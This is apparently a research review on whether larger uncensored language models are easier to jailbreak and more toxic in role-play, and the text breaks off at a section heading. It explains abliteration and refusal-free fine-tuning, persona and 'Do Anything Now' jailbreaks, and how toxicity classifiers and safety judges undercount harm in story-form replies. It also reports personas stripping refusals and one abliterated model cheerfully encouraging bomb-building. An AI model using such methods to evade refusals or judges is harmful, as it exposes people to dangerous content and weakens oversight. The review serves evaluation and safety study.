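# Are larger uncensored language models easier to jailbreak and more toxic in role-play?

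## What the claim means and how it is measured

An uncensored language model is an AI text generator that answers requests most commercial chatbots refuse, because someone removed its tendency to refuse or never trained it to. People run such models on their own computers for anything from coding to erotic fiction, and some use them for role-play, where the model speaks as a character. The claim is that role-play prompts more easily get larger uncensored models to answer requests they would otherwise refuse, and that larger models write more toxic text in character. Both parts are hard to test. The first means little for a model that rarely refuses, and the tools that count harmful and toxic replies make errors that may themselves vary with model size.

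### Models, sizes and refusals

A language model writes text one fragment at a time, each time computing which fragment is likely to come next. It does this using a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) compares to the knobs and dials of a machine. A model's size is its number of parameters, usually given in billions, so an 8B model has eight billion. Developers often release a model family, a set of models of different sizes built by nearly the same recipe. Comparisons within one family show the effect of size most clearly, because models from different developers also differ in many other ways.

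A developer first trains a base model, which only continues the text it is given, whether that is a news story or a rant. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, and most developers also train it to refuse harmful requests, which makes it a safety-trained model. If the developer then publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download and change it.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of public model repositories, defines uncensoring as deliberately removing the refusal behaviour that safety training put into a model's weights, as opposed to switching off an external filter. There are several ways to do this. Fine-tuning without refusals trains the model further on example conversations in which the assistant always complies. Abliteration edits the weights to cancel the internal pattern that produces refusals. Merging blends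 an uncensored model with another model, such as one that reasons better. Some developers tune models for role-play by training them on stories and in-character conversation. According to 10a Labs, the company Venice.ai sells an uncensored role-play model separately from its general uncensored one.

These kinds overlap. *NeuralDaredevil-8B*, described in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), began as a merge of several models from Meta's Llama 3 family. Its maker abliterated it, then fine-tuned it on pairs of better and worse answers to restore abilities that the abliteration had damaged. "Uncensored" therefore covers several treatments, and if a 70B uncensored model behaves worse than an 8B one, the difference may come from how their makers modified them. Much of the variety is also among small models, since 41% of the entries in the survey by 10a Labs have 3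 to 8 billion parameters, the range that ordinary graphics cards and laptops handle best.

A persona is a character or role a prompt tells the model to adopt, such as a patient teacher or a sadistic villain. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it not to produce, and many jailbreaks use a persona to do this.

### Level, uplift and severity

A jailbreak works by getting past refusals, and an uncensored model has few of them. 10a Labs repeats a reported refusal rate of 2.2% for a 24B model that Venice.ai commissioned. If that figure is right, a persona can turn refusal into compliance for at most about two requests in a hundred, so it makes little sense to call the model easy to jailbreak. But uncensoring can leave more refusals in place for a persona to overcome, and even a model that never refuses can give more or less toxic answers. The claim therefore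 makes sense only if one specifies which of three things it means.

The claim may mean that a larger uncensored model complies with more harmful requests than a smaller one, with or without a persona. To test this, a tester would take a small and a large model from one family, uncensor both by the same method, send them the same list of harmful requests, and count how many each complies with.

The claim may instead be about uplift, the rise in harmful output when the tester adds a persona to the same request. Level and uplift can be very different for the same model. A model that already complies with every request has the highest possible level of harmful output, so adding a persona produces no uplift. If a strict model complies only when given a villain persona, its level is low but its uplift for that persona is large. "Easier to jailbreak through role-play" most naturally refers to uplift,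 though people who say it may mean only the level.

The claim may instead be about severity, meaning how toxic the model's in-character text is. Severity can differ even between models that comply with almost every request. If an 8B and a 70B uncensored model each comply with 97% of requests, they have the same level of compliance and almost no room for uplift, but the larger one could still write more toxic text.

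Differences in ability complicate all three. A small model may comply with a request for malicious code but produce nonsense. If the tester counts only usable answers, the larger model scores as more compliant even when both models attempt such requests equally often. Ability also affects measures of cruelty, because writing convincingly cruel text takes some fluency.

### Harmful text and toxic text

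Complying with a harmful request and writing toxic text are separate outcomes. A polite letter that swindles a pensioner is harmful but contains no rude words, while most classifiers would rate a foul-mouthed pirate in a comic story as toxic even though the text is harmless. A measure of rudeness would also miss harmful replies that are friendly in tone. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism consortium, told WXXI News that some abliterated models have a bubbly persona, and that in a demonstration one responded to the idea of building a bomb with cheerful encouragement.

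Measures of toxicity and of jailbreaking can also diverge. In tests of community models, *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) found toxic output in 10% of cases for an uncensored version of Llama-2-7B but in only 0.8% for an abliterated version of Gemma-2-2B. The base models differ, so the gap does not isolate the effect of either treatment or of size. But the Gemma result shows that a model with its refusals removed can still write very little toxic text when nobody asks for it. Evidence that larger models are more toxic therefore does not show that they are easier to jailbreak, or vice versa.

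### How toxicity classifiers work and where they err

A toxicity classifier is a model that gives a text a toxicity score from 0 to 1, which estimates how likely readers are to find the text rude, hateful or threatening. Its makers collect online comments, have people label them, and train the classifier to predict the labels. Researchers usually turn the score into a yes or no. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) counts a text as unsafe if it scores 0.5 or higher, while other studies use a threshold of 0.7.

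The best-known classifier is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) cites an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 on Perspective's own test sets, which means that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 97% of the time. Perspective is less accurate on dialogue. For *Why So Toxic?* (2022), three of the researchers labelled chatbot conversations by hand. Only 53% of the queries that Perspective flagged were toxic in their view, and it caught 64% of those they considered toxic. They still thought it accurate enough for their purpose.

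Some of Perspective's errors follow a pattern. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compared Perspective's scores with people's ratings and categorized the worst disagreements. Among the comments that Perspective scored high and people rated low, 82% were harmless profanity. Among those it scored low and people found toxic, the largest category was identity attacks in ordinary language, and others were calmly worded suggestions for killing people. A persona that swears will therefore score as more toxic than one that calmly argues that some group deserves less.

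Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and list further faults, several of which bear directly on role-play:

- Perspective scores a text without its context, so a villain's threat inside a scene counts the same as a threat in a comment thread.
- It scores only the first 501 characters, some ninety words. A long reply that opens with scenery and turns vicious in the third paragraph gets the score of the scenery.
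- Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored a standard collection of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, so scores from different years do not lie on one scale.
- The score does not measure severity. It reflects the classifier's confidence, normalised on a test set that is half toxic and half not.

The last fault is the biggest problem for reading the scores as a measure of severity. A text that scores 0.9 is not necessarily more toxic than one that scores 0.6, because the score is the probability the classifier assigns to the text being toxic at all. Average toxicity scores by model size are therefore closer to a measure of how often the models write something recognisably rude than of how vicious they get.

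Fiction distorts toxicity scores further. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) notes that in one large training collection the books scored as more toxic on average than the news or Wikipedia. It also argues that Perspective is unlikely to give meaningful scores to generated text that differs much from online comments in length, topic or style, and role-play differs in all three. No study in this literature seems to offer a clean error rate for role-play, so the size of the distortion is a guess, but we should expect a model that plays a brutal character well to score as more toxic.

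Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, avoids silent changes because researchers can keep a fixed copy, but it shares Perspective's other problems. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, it was trained on three sets of comments that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Its documentation also warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. Researchers will need a replacement for Perspective soon because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. After that, nobody can rerun the older measurements.

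### How judges work and where they err

Compliance is usually measured by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a judge marks as fulfilled. The judge may be a person, a program that searches the reply for refusal phrases, or, most often now, a language model that reads both the request and the reply. Searching for refusal phrases works particularly poorly for uncensored models, because it counts any reply without one as a success, even gibberish.

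Model judges are less accurate when a reply is written as a story. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 replies that people had labelled, half of them harmful, and had another model retell each one in a narrative style. A human annotator who read the retold versions agreed with every original label, so the harm was still there. The judge from HarmBench, a standard set of jailbreak tests, missed 12% of the harmful replies in their original form and 36% after the retelling. The share missed rose from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma, Google's safety classifier, and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. Llama Guard, from Meta, did not miss more harm but wrongly flagged more harmless replies. The test had only 50 harmful replies, so HarmBench's change amounts to 12 texts and the exact percentages deserve little weight. The direction of the change still matters, because if a persona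 makes a model answer in the form of a story, some judges will undercount the harm and the uplift will look smaller than it is.

Other errors push the count up. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of four automatic judges with human labels for 6,642 replies from four models, most of them produced under attack. On a balanced selection of these replies, the judges did only slightly better than chance. People labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result therefore describes performance on hard cases rather than in an ordinary test run. Among these hard cases, replies from smaller models were slightly harder to judge than replies from larger ones, and the resulting errors can be mistaken for an effect of model size.

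Incoherent replies are probably one source of judging error. A small model that loses the thread of a long prompt may produce fragments containing alarming words, which a judge may mistake for an answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that accept invented or useless answers as successes, and one that flagged replies containing only technical markers and no words. Some studies count incoherent replies separately, which helps only if readers look at both numbers. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are also less reliable when the criterion is subjective, such as whether a villain's monologue goes too far.

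### Why success rates from different studies rarely compare

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates (ASRs): the rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, and each must be a valid measurement of it. Published comparisons often fail the first condition. In one study of Llama 2, a model from 2023, a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an established one on 31%. However, the established attack got one reply per request, while the new one got 392 under varying settings and essentially counted as successful if any of them was harmful. A request that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The gap between 31% and 89% therefore does not by itself show which attack is better. The same problem arises when one tester tries a single persona and another tries fifty and keeps the best.

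The choice of requests can also distort the measurement. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one widely used list of 160 "harmful" prompts includes a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Models answered between 31% and 52% of the requests on that list without any jailbreak. Including harmless questions raises every model's answer rate and pushes uncensored models, whose rates are already high, to the top of the scale.

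Then there is the judge. If a model truly complies with a share α of requests, the rate that the study reports will on average be

reported ASR = (share of harmful replies the judge catches) × α + (share of harmless replies it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

Suppose two models both truly comply half the time, and the judge correctly labels 80% of each model's replies. If it catches 76% of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, that model's reported rate is 46%. With figures of 90% and 30%, the second model's reported rate is 60%. The 14-point difference comes entirely from the judge's errors. Ruling this out would require separate error rates for each model. Few studies report them, although Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, did check agreement between judge and human for each of twelve models.

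### Points, ratios and log-odds

Whether a persona affects bigger models more depends on how one expresses the rise it causes, even with a perfect judge. As an example, three invented models receive the same harmful requests, first plainly and then with a persona.

| Invented model | Plain | With persona | Rise in points | Ratio | Rise in log-odds | Share of non-compliant replies that the persona turns |
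|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, safety-trained | 10% | 50% | 40 | 5.0 | 2.20 | 44% |
| Large, safety-trained | 2% | 15% | 13 | 7.5 | 2.16 | 13% |
| Uncensored | 85% | 97% | 12 | 1.1 | 1.74 | 80% |

The persona affects the small model three times as much as the large one in percentage points, but it affects the large model more by ratio. In the last column, the uncensored model is far ahead of both. The conclusion therefore depends on the choice of column.

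The odds of a success are p/(1−p), so 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9 and 50% to even odds. The persona therefore multiplies the small model's odds by 9, and the log-odds column shows the natural logarithm of that factor, 2.20. The large model's odds grow by a factor of 8.6, which gives 2.16. On this scale the persona has almost the same effect on both models, which differ mainly in their starting rates. Pal recommends log-odds because a rise in percentage points depends heavily on the starting rate, and a ratio of rates can never exceed one divided by the starting rate (1.18 for the uncensored model). Log-odds have no such cap. Percentage points are more useful to someone who runs a service with a million users and cares how many more harmful replies go out.

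Uncensored models are also harder to compare because their rates start close to the maximum. A model that starts at 85% can rise by only 15 points. If a persona multiplies the odds by 5.7 in one such model and by 20 in a larger one that also starts at 85%, their rates rise to 97% and 99.1%. The effect on the larger model is three and a half times as strong but adds only about two more replies per hundred, which is well within the noise of a test with a hundred requests. A study could therefore wrongly report that size makes no difference.

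Log-odds can show such a difference, but they are very sensitive to judge error near 0% and 100%. If a judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, which is better than most of the judges above do on difficult material, the uncensored model's measured rates become 77% and 87%, and its rise in log-odds shrinks from 1.74 to 0.72. The rise for the small safety-trained model shrinks from 2.20 to 1.76, and for the large one from 2.16 to 1.10, so the persona appears to affect these two models quite differently even though its actual effect on them was almost equal. To find a persona effect in uncensored models, a tester has to choose requests that those models still refuse fairly often, or have people grade how bad each reply is.

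## Toxicity and size in models without safety training

Base models are not trained to refuse requests, so testing them is the clearest way to see how size affects toxic output. Since 2020, researchers have done this by giving a model the opening of a text and scoring the toxicity of what it writes next. In the best-controlled of these tests, larger models continue toxic openings with more toxic text than the smallest models do. But most of the increase occurs below about 3 to 7 billion parameters, and the choice of training text seems to matter more than size.

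### How the test works

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) is the standard test for toxic continuations. It uses 100,000 English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective API's toxicity scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The first half of each sentence, about a dozen words, is the opening that a model continues. About 22,000 openings scored 0.5 or higher and counted as toxic. Each model wrote 25 short continuations of every opening, and Perspective scored those too. Running the same openings through a smaller and a larger model shows the effect of size, provided both were trained on the same text.

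Their main measure is the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores as toxic. With so many attempts, this share has little room to rise. If a larger model doubled the chance of toxicity per attempt from 8% to 16%, the share would rise only from 88% to 99%.

The number of attempts also affects comparisons between studies. Gehman and colleagues found at least one toxic continuation for 48% of harmless openings when they tested the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Surana and colleagues retested that version in 2026 with one continuation per opening, and 4.2% of the continuations were toxic.

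Perspective is also somewhat less reliable on machine-written text. Gehman and colleagues judged 100 GPT-2 continuations by hand and agreed with Perspective on 80% of them, compared with 88% for text from the web.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and Gopher

The 2020 results showed almost no effect of size. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, produced toxic text for 87% of toxic openings and 50% of harmless ones. The smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, did so for 88% and 48%. GPT-3 is about 1,400 times larger, and this comparison is fairer than most between separate models because OpenAI designed GPT-3's training text to resemble GPT-2's. The most toxic of the five models tested was GPT-1, which is smaller still. GPT-1 was trained on a collection of books, and 9.1% of the sentences Gehman and colleagues sampled from those books scored as toxic.

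Gehman and colleagues also compared two sizes of GPT-2, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. Their rates were within two percentage points of each other on both kinds of opening. The larger model did clearly worse only with no opening, with a rate of 45% against 33% for the smaller one. They concluded that size had a minor effect.

In 2021 DeepMind ran a fuller test on its Gopher family, six base models with 44 million to 280 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. Its researchers used a tenth of the 2020 openings and again drew 25 continuations for each, but measured average toxicity as well as the worst of the 25. At every size, more toxic openings led to more toxic continuations. *GLaM* (2021) reports the same close link for a Google model. In the Gopher family, the link grew stronger with size, so larger models gave more toxic continuations to the same toxic opening,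 but this effect levelled off at about 7.1 billion parameters. Even the largest model's continuations were on average less toxic than the openings.

In one of DeepMind's examples, the prompt called a politician a racist and a sexist. The 44M model continued with a muddled passage about several politicians, which scored 0.10 for toxicity. The 1.4B model added more accusations and scored 0.59, and the 280B model produced a fluent tirade. Part of the rise in average toxicity with size therefore probably comes from small models writing too poorly to stay on the subject.

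Without a prompt, the larger models were no more toxic than the smaller ones. The share of text that scored above 0.5 for toxicity was 0.4% for the 280B model, 0.6% for the 44M model and 0.8% for the training data.

However, the same six models show no clear trend on the 2020 measure. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

| Gopher family | No opening | Harmless opening | Toxic opening | Gap between harmless and toxic openings, in log-odds |
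|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44M | 20% | 37% | 85% | 2.27 |
| 117M | 20% | 41% | 88% | 2.36 |
| 417M | 20% | 44% | 90% | 2.44 |
| 1.4B | 19% | 44% | 91% | 2.55 |
| 7.1B | 13% | 36% | 87% | 2.48 |
| 280B | 15% | 38% | 89% | 2.58 |

This partly reconciles the 2020 and 2021 findings. Given a toxic opening and 25 attempts, a small model will usually produce something toxic, but a large model does so more consistently. That difference affects the average toxicity score much more than the highest score among the 25 attempts.

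The last column, calculated from the two before it, is a rough proxy for uplift. A toxic opening multiplied the odds of a toxic continuation by about 10 in the smallest model and about 13 in the largest. This increase is in the same direction as the averages, but it is small and based on rounded figures, and the toxic openings differ from the harmless ones in more than tone.

Changing the training text affected toxicity at least as much as changing the size. DeepMind trained another 1.4B model on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and its toxicity rate for harmless openings was 37% instead of 44%. Gehman and colleagues got much larger shifts by training the small GPT-2 further on about 150,000 documents. Its rate for harmless openings rose from 48% to 77% with very toxic documents and fell to 23% with very clean ones. The differences between sizes in the Gopher family are much smaller.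 People who fine-tune models to make them uncensored also choose the training text, so their choices could easily affect toxicity more than size does.

### LLaMA, Pythia and the limits of the trend

Later studies disagreed as well. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) cites the 2023 papers that introduced Meta's LLaMA and Llama 2, which reported that toxicity rises with size, and a 2022 study in which larger models were not necessarily more toxic. Jain, Kumar and colleagues, who wrote the 2024 paper, suspected that size matters only within a model family. They tested this with a new collection of 425,000 document openings in 17 languages. Each opening is the first half of a document, and the average length is about 400 tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The models continued 5,000 openings in each language, ten times each.

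Across all the base models tested, the correlation between parameter count and toxicity was 0.015, practically zero. Knowing only that one base model is larger than another from a different developer is therefore almost no help in predicting which is more toxic.

Within a single family, however, toxicity rose with size, mostly below 1 billion parameters. Pythia is a set of base models built for research, with the same training data and settings at every size. On the English openings, average toxicity was 0.21 at 70 million parameters, 0.25 at 160 million, 0.31 at 1 billion, 0.32 at 2.8 billion and 0.33 at 12 billion. Every model with at least 1 billion parameters was more toxic than the smallest by at least 0.3 standard deviations, a modest but clear effect. The difference between the 2.8 and 12 billion models was at most 0.1 standard deviations. The share of openings with at least one toxic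 continuation out of ten rose from 38% for the smallest model to 49% at 1 billion parameters, and was also 49% at 12 billion.

The size at which toxicity levels off seems to vary by model family. It was near 2.8 billion parameters for Pythia and near 7.1 billion for Gopher. Jain and colleagues found that the Llama 2 base model still became slightly more toxic between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Its average toxicity across four languages rose from 0.27 to 0.30, only about an eighth of a standard deviation. If base models keep getting more toxic beyond this range, they do so slowly.

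### Base models and instruction-trained models

Most uncensored chat models have been trained to follow instructions, and this training weakens the link between the toxicity of an opening and the toxicity of the model's continuation. Jain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between the two in base models but only 0.44 in instruction-trained models, whose average toxicity was also about 0.4 standard deviations lower. Some of the instruction-trained models may have learned to refuse during the same training, so these figures do not show how much of the drop would remain after uncensoring.

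Size also had no consistent effect on toxicity in models with safety training. Llama 2-Chat, the safety-trained version of Llama 2, had an average toxicity score of 0.093 at 7 billion parameters, 0.076 at 13 billion and 0.096 at 70 billion. Tülu 2-DPO, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 2 and trained on people's or models' preferences between answers, averaged 0.096, 0.108 and 0.106 at the same sizes. Every difference involving a 70B model was under 0.15 standard deviations, and Jain and colleagues did not conclude whether toxicity rose or fell with size.

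Their full results include other instruction-trained families that say more about models with few refusals:

- BLOOMZ, a multilingual family, comes closest to an uncensored one because its developers trained it on ordinary language tasks rather than on refusals. In the languages with the most training data, its average rose from 0.142 at 560 million parameters to 0.176 at 1.1 billion, then hardly changed up to 7.1 billion (0.182). The smallest model's low score may be misleading, since Jain and colleagues suspect that its short, poor replies explain it.
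- Tülu 2 without the preference training rose from 0.087 at 7 billion to 0.135 at 13 billion. The share of openings with a toxic continuation doubled, from 12% to 24%.
- Swallow, a Japanese family built on Llama 2, fell slightly in its instruction-trained version, from 0.159 at 7 billion to 0.145 at 70 billion.

In BLOOMZ, as in Pythia, toxicity rises with size at first and then levels off. The other two results point in opposite directions, and each comparison covers only two or three sizes. The Tülu 2 result is the most relevant to the claim because people actually run models of those sizes, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence.

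### Newer models

Somewhat newer base models also continue toxic openings with toxic text. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, tested seven models released between 2022 and 2024. The base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B had toxicity rates of 98% or more after toxic openings and 20% to 22% after harmless ones. Instruction training cut the rate after toxic openings to 63% for Llama 3.1 and 79% for Mistral.

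These rates are probably the share of openings that drew at least one toxic continuation, although the paper calls them average toxicity scores. An average of 98% would exceed the expected maximum of 0.84 to 0.86 that the paper gives for the same models.

Zhang and colleagues did not set out to test size. Their only substantially larger model, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, had rates of 87% after toxic openings and 6% after harmless ones, both lower than those of the same company's 7B base model. But Mixtral consists of eight sub-networks and uses only some of them at a time, so the two models differ in design as well as size. The 2026 replication by Surana and colleagues used only the smallest GPT-2, so it cannot show an effect of size either. These studies show that the mirroring persists, but not whether it still grows with size in newer model families.

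### From a toxic opening to a toxic persona

A toxic opening and a toxic persona both set a tone before the model writes anything. If larger models match the tone of their prompt more closely, they should write more villainous text when given a villain's lines. But a persona often only describes a character, without the sample of toxic writing that an opening provides. "You are a ruthless warlord" contains no insults, so the model has to infer how such a character talks.

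In an experiment closer to this situation, DeepMind's researchers gave the Gopher models a prompt describing a respectful, polite and inclusive assistant, then asked toxic questions. The replies did not become more toxic with size, and from 117 million parameters upwards they became slightly less toxic, except after the most toxic questions. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic saw a similar flattening in 2021 with other models and another classifier. DeepMind's researchers suggested that larger models may follow the description in the prompt more closely.

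If that is right, a larger base model should also play a cruel character more faithfully, which would support the claim that larger uncensored models are more toxic in role-play. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment only tested a polite character. The result may not apply to cruel characters, especially after instruction training, which pushes most models towards politeness.

People choosing an uncensored model usually compare sizes like 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In Gopher and Pythia, nearly all of the increase in toxicity had already happened by 8 billion. On this evidence alone, we should expect a 70B uncensored model to be about as toxic as an 8B one with the same training, or slightly more so.

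The openings in these tests run from a dozen words to a few hundred, but a role-play conversation can go on for many pages. Jain and colleagues found that their long openings drew more toxicity than an earlier set of shorter ones, and they thought length was the likely reason. A large model that keeps track of a long, increasingly brutal scene might become more toxic than a small one, and a test of a single continuation would miss this.

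These tests support the claim about jailbreaking much less than the claim about toxicity, because nobody asked the base models to do anything they might have refused. Toxicity scores also measure harm only partly. On the English texts, Jain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between Perspective's toxicity scores and Llama Guard's harm scores.

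## Experiments that give a model a persona

Naming or describing a character can raise a model's toxicity several times over, or raise a jailbreak's success rate from almost zero to more than half. But the effect varies widely between models and requests, and some personas make a model safer. Most of these experiments test a single model or one model per developer, so they cannot isolate the effect of size. One tests a larger and a smaller model from the same family, and whether personas affect the larger one more depends on the attack and the list of requests.

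### A sixfold rise in ChatGPT

In March 2023, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues had GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, speak as 90 different personas (*Toxicity in ChatGPT*, 2023). These ranged from dictators, journalists and athletes to bare descriptions such as "a bad person". The researchers put each persona in the system prompt, an instruction that applies to the whole conversation, and told the model to copy the character's style and choice of words. They then asked for mostly negative remarks about more than 120 subjects, such as countries, religions and professions. They also had each persona continue 2,000 of the openings that Gehman and colleagues had collected. Perspective scored the replies, which numbered just over half a million.

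| Persona | Toxicity of remarks | Share of requests for toxic remarks answered | Toxicity of continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% | 0.11 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% | 0.42 |
| A nasty person | 0.63 | 92% | 0.53 |
| Dictators (average of 15) | 0.40 | 86% | 0.16 |
| Businesspeople (average of 6) | 0.15 | 52% | 0.11 |

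The persona "a terrible person" produced the highest toxicity score for remarks, 0.64, which was about six times the score with no persona. Refusals also nearly disappeared. With the persona "a bad person", the odds that ChatGPT would answer a request for something toxic were about 160 times as high.

The score for each remark is that of the most toxic of five replies. If a persona removes refusals, more of the five are real answers, and the highest score will tend to rise even if no single answer is more toxic than before. The model wrote only one continuation per opening, and the toxicity of the continuations still rose almost sixfold for "a nasty person", so picking the worst reply does not fully explain the effect.

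Named characters had less effect on sentence continuations. ChatGPT playing dictators was nearly four times as toxic as plain ChatGPT when it had to say something negative about a subject, but less than twice as toxic when it continued a sentence. A character's effect therefore depends partly on whether the task gives the model something to be toxic about.

Toxicity in role-play also depends on what the model has learned about the character. Deshpande and colleagues asked a related OpenAI model how likely each persona was to be "bad", and its answers correlated at 0.7 with the toxicity of ChatGPT's replies in that role. Even among male politicians, toxicity ranged from 0.13 for Nelson Mandela to 0.35 for Richard Nixon.

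### When the request matters more than the role

A smaller test later that year found much weaker effects. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT*, gave GPT-4 three sets of five roles. The first set was a random sample from a public collection, the second was the roles from that collection that had produced the most toxic replies, and the third was film and television characters known for foul language. In each role, the model answered 10 ordinary requests and 20 requests for an insult.

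| Role | Ordinary requests | Requests for an insult |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Random roles | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Most toxic roles in the collection | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Foul-mouthed characters | 0.13 | 0.58 |

Asking for an insult raised the average score by 0.44 without a role. The foul-mouthed characters added only 0.04 to that increase, and the other roles reduced it. The 0.04 may be noise, because in another part of the paper the same insult requests averaged 0.48 without a role.

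The two studies seem to conflict partly because they tested different models and personas. ChatGPT on GPT-3.5 refused most requests for toxic remarks until it was given a persona, whereas GPT-4 answered all 20 requests for an insult even without one, so a persona could change only how nasty its insults were. An uncensored model also rarely refuses, so its toxicity may depend more on what the user asks for than on which character it plays. Deshpande and colleagues got their highest toxicity scores by describing someone as nasty and telling the model to imitate that person closely, while the prompts for the foul-mouthed characters in the GPT-4 test gave only a name and the title of a film or show.

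The experiments don't show that personas affect larger models less. Most people assume that GPT-4 is much larger than GPT-3.5, but the experiments used different roles and requests, and OpenAI also changed the training between the two models.

### Jailbreaks that play a character

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users had shared online, many of which cast the model as a character that ignores its rules. They grouped the prompts by wording and tested prompts from the 11 largest groups on six models, using 390 questions from areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted.

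The share of toxic replies was over 22% for the group the researchers called "Toxic", 19% for "Narrative" and 13% for "Opposite". Shen and colleagues attribute these high figures to prompts that explicitly demand swearing or insults. The share was only 0.01% for "Basic", the group built around the original "do anything now" character, so a character that ignores all rules is not necessarily rude.

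The most successful jailbreak prompts in the "Toxic" group and in another group, "Advanced", both got ChatGPT to answer about 99% of the questions. Yet the "Advanced" prompts produced less toxic language than any of the three groups above.

The study also included Dolly, a 6.9B model from Databricks that is close to uncensored because it was trained to follow instructions but not given the human feedback training that taught ChatGPT to refuse. The table compares Dolly and ChatGPT on all the questions and on only those about illegal activity. The illegal activity questions are a better test because the full list includes requests for financial and legal advice.

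| Model and questions | Without a jailbreak | Average with jailbreak prompts | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, all questions | 41% | 69% | 1.14 |
| Dolly, all questions | 86% | 87% | 0.11 |
| ChatGPT, illegal activity | 5% | 52% | 2.95 |
| Dolly, illegal activity | 77% | 77% | 0 |

Dolly's high starting rate does not explain the gap, because the rate barely rises even in log-odds. The averages hide some variation, since many prompts worked badly while the most effective raised Dolly's rate to 94%. Some of Dolly's failures may also have been poor answers rather than refusals. Still, this is fairly direct evidence that uplift can be small in a model that rarely refuses. Shen and colleagues tested only one size of Dolly.

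### The same persona in different models

Liu, Feng and colleagues (*Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, 2026) repeated the 2023 ChatGPT experiment on four Chinese models: Alibaba's Qwen-Turbo, Baidu's Ernie 4.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Standard. They translated the personas, dropped those that made little sense in China, and asked the models for remarks about 240 social groups. They worded the request six ways, from "say something good" to "say something toxic". They collected three replies to every combination, about 1.48 million texts in total.

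The same personas affected the models very differently. The table orders the models by how often they refused. The ratio compares a model's toxicity under a persona with its toxicity without one, and the rise in score is a regression estimate of the average difference a category of persona makes.

| Model | Approximate refusal rate on first attempts | Effect of simple personas on refusals | Example of a high toxicity ratio | Example of a rise in toxicity score |
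|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan | 50% | Fewer for good and normal people, more for bad ones | 1.3 | 0.075 (simple personas) |
| Qwen | 30% | Fewer | 9.4 ("hateful") | 0.145 (simple personas) |
| Ernie | 20% | Fewer | Over 40 ("dreadful") | About 0.21 (simple personas) |
| DeepSeek | 7% | More | Over 10 ("nasty") | Nearly 0.40 (ancient dictators) |

Ernie has by far the highest ratio of toxicity with a persona to toxicity without one, mostly because its toxicity without a persona was close to zero. For example, a rise from 0.005 to 0.2 is fortyfold, but a score of 0.2 is still well below the usual threshold for toxic text. DeepSeek had the largest absolute increase.

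A persona can make a model both harder to jailbreak and more toxic. Simple personas made DeepSeek refuse more often, but the replies it did give were much more toxic, at least when the persona was a normal or bad person.

The rise in toxicity in the last column gets larger as the refusal rate falls. Liu and colleagues also observe that the effect of personas is clearer in models that refuse less. If this holds more widely, an uncensored model could become much more toxic under a persona even though the persona barely changes how often it complies. But the pattern is based on four models from four developers, and the figure for DeepSeek comes from a different category of persona. Refusals also distort the toxicity scores, because the researchers scored only replies that were not refusals, and a cautious model may have refused the requests that would have produced its most toxic text.

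Toxicity also depended on whom the remark was about, with remarks about people's appearance or sexual orientation among the most toxic. In DeepSeek, the choice of target group raised the toxicity score by up to 0.13 and the wording of the request raised it by about 0.07, but the most toxic category of persona raised it far more. In GPT-4, the request mattered more than the persona, so neither ranking seems to hold for language models in general.

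Despite the large dataset, two of the measurements may be inaccurate. The program that detected refusals was trained only on Qwen's replies, so it may have missed refusals that other models phrase differently. Liu and colleagues warn that Perspective may miss cultural nuances in Chinese.

### Ordinary personas and jailbreak success

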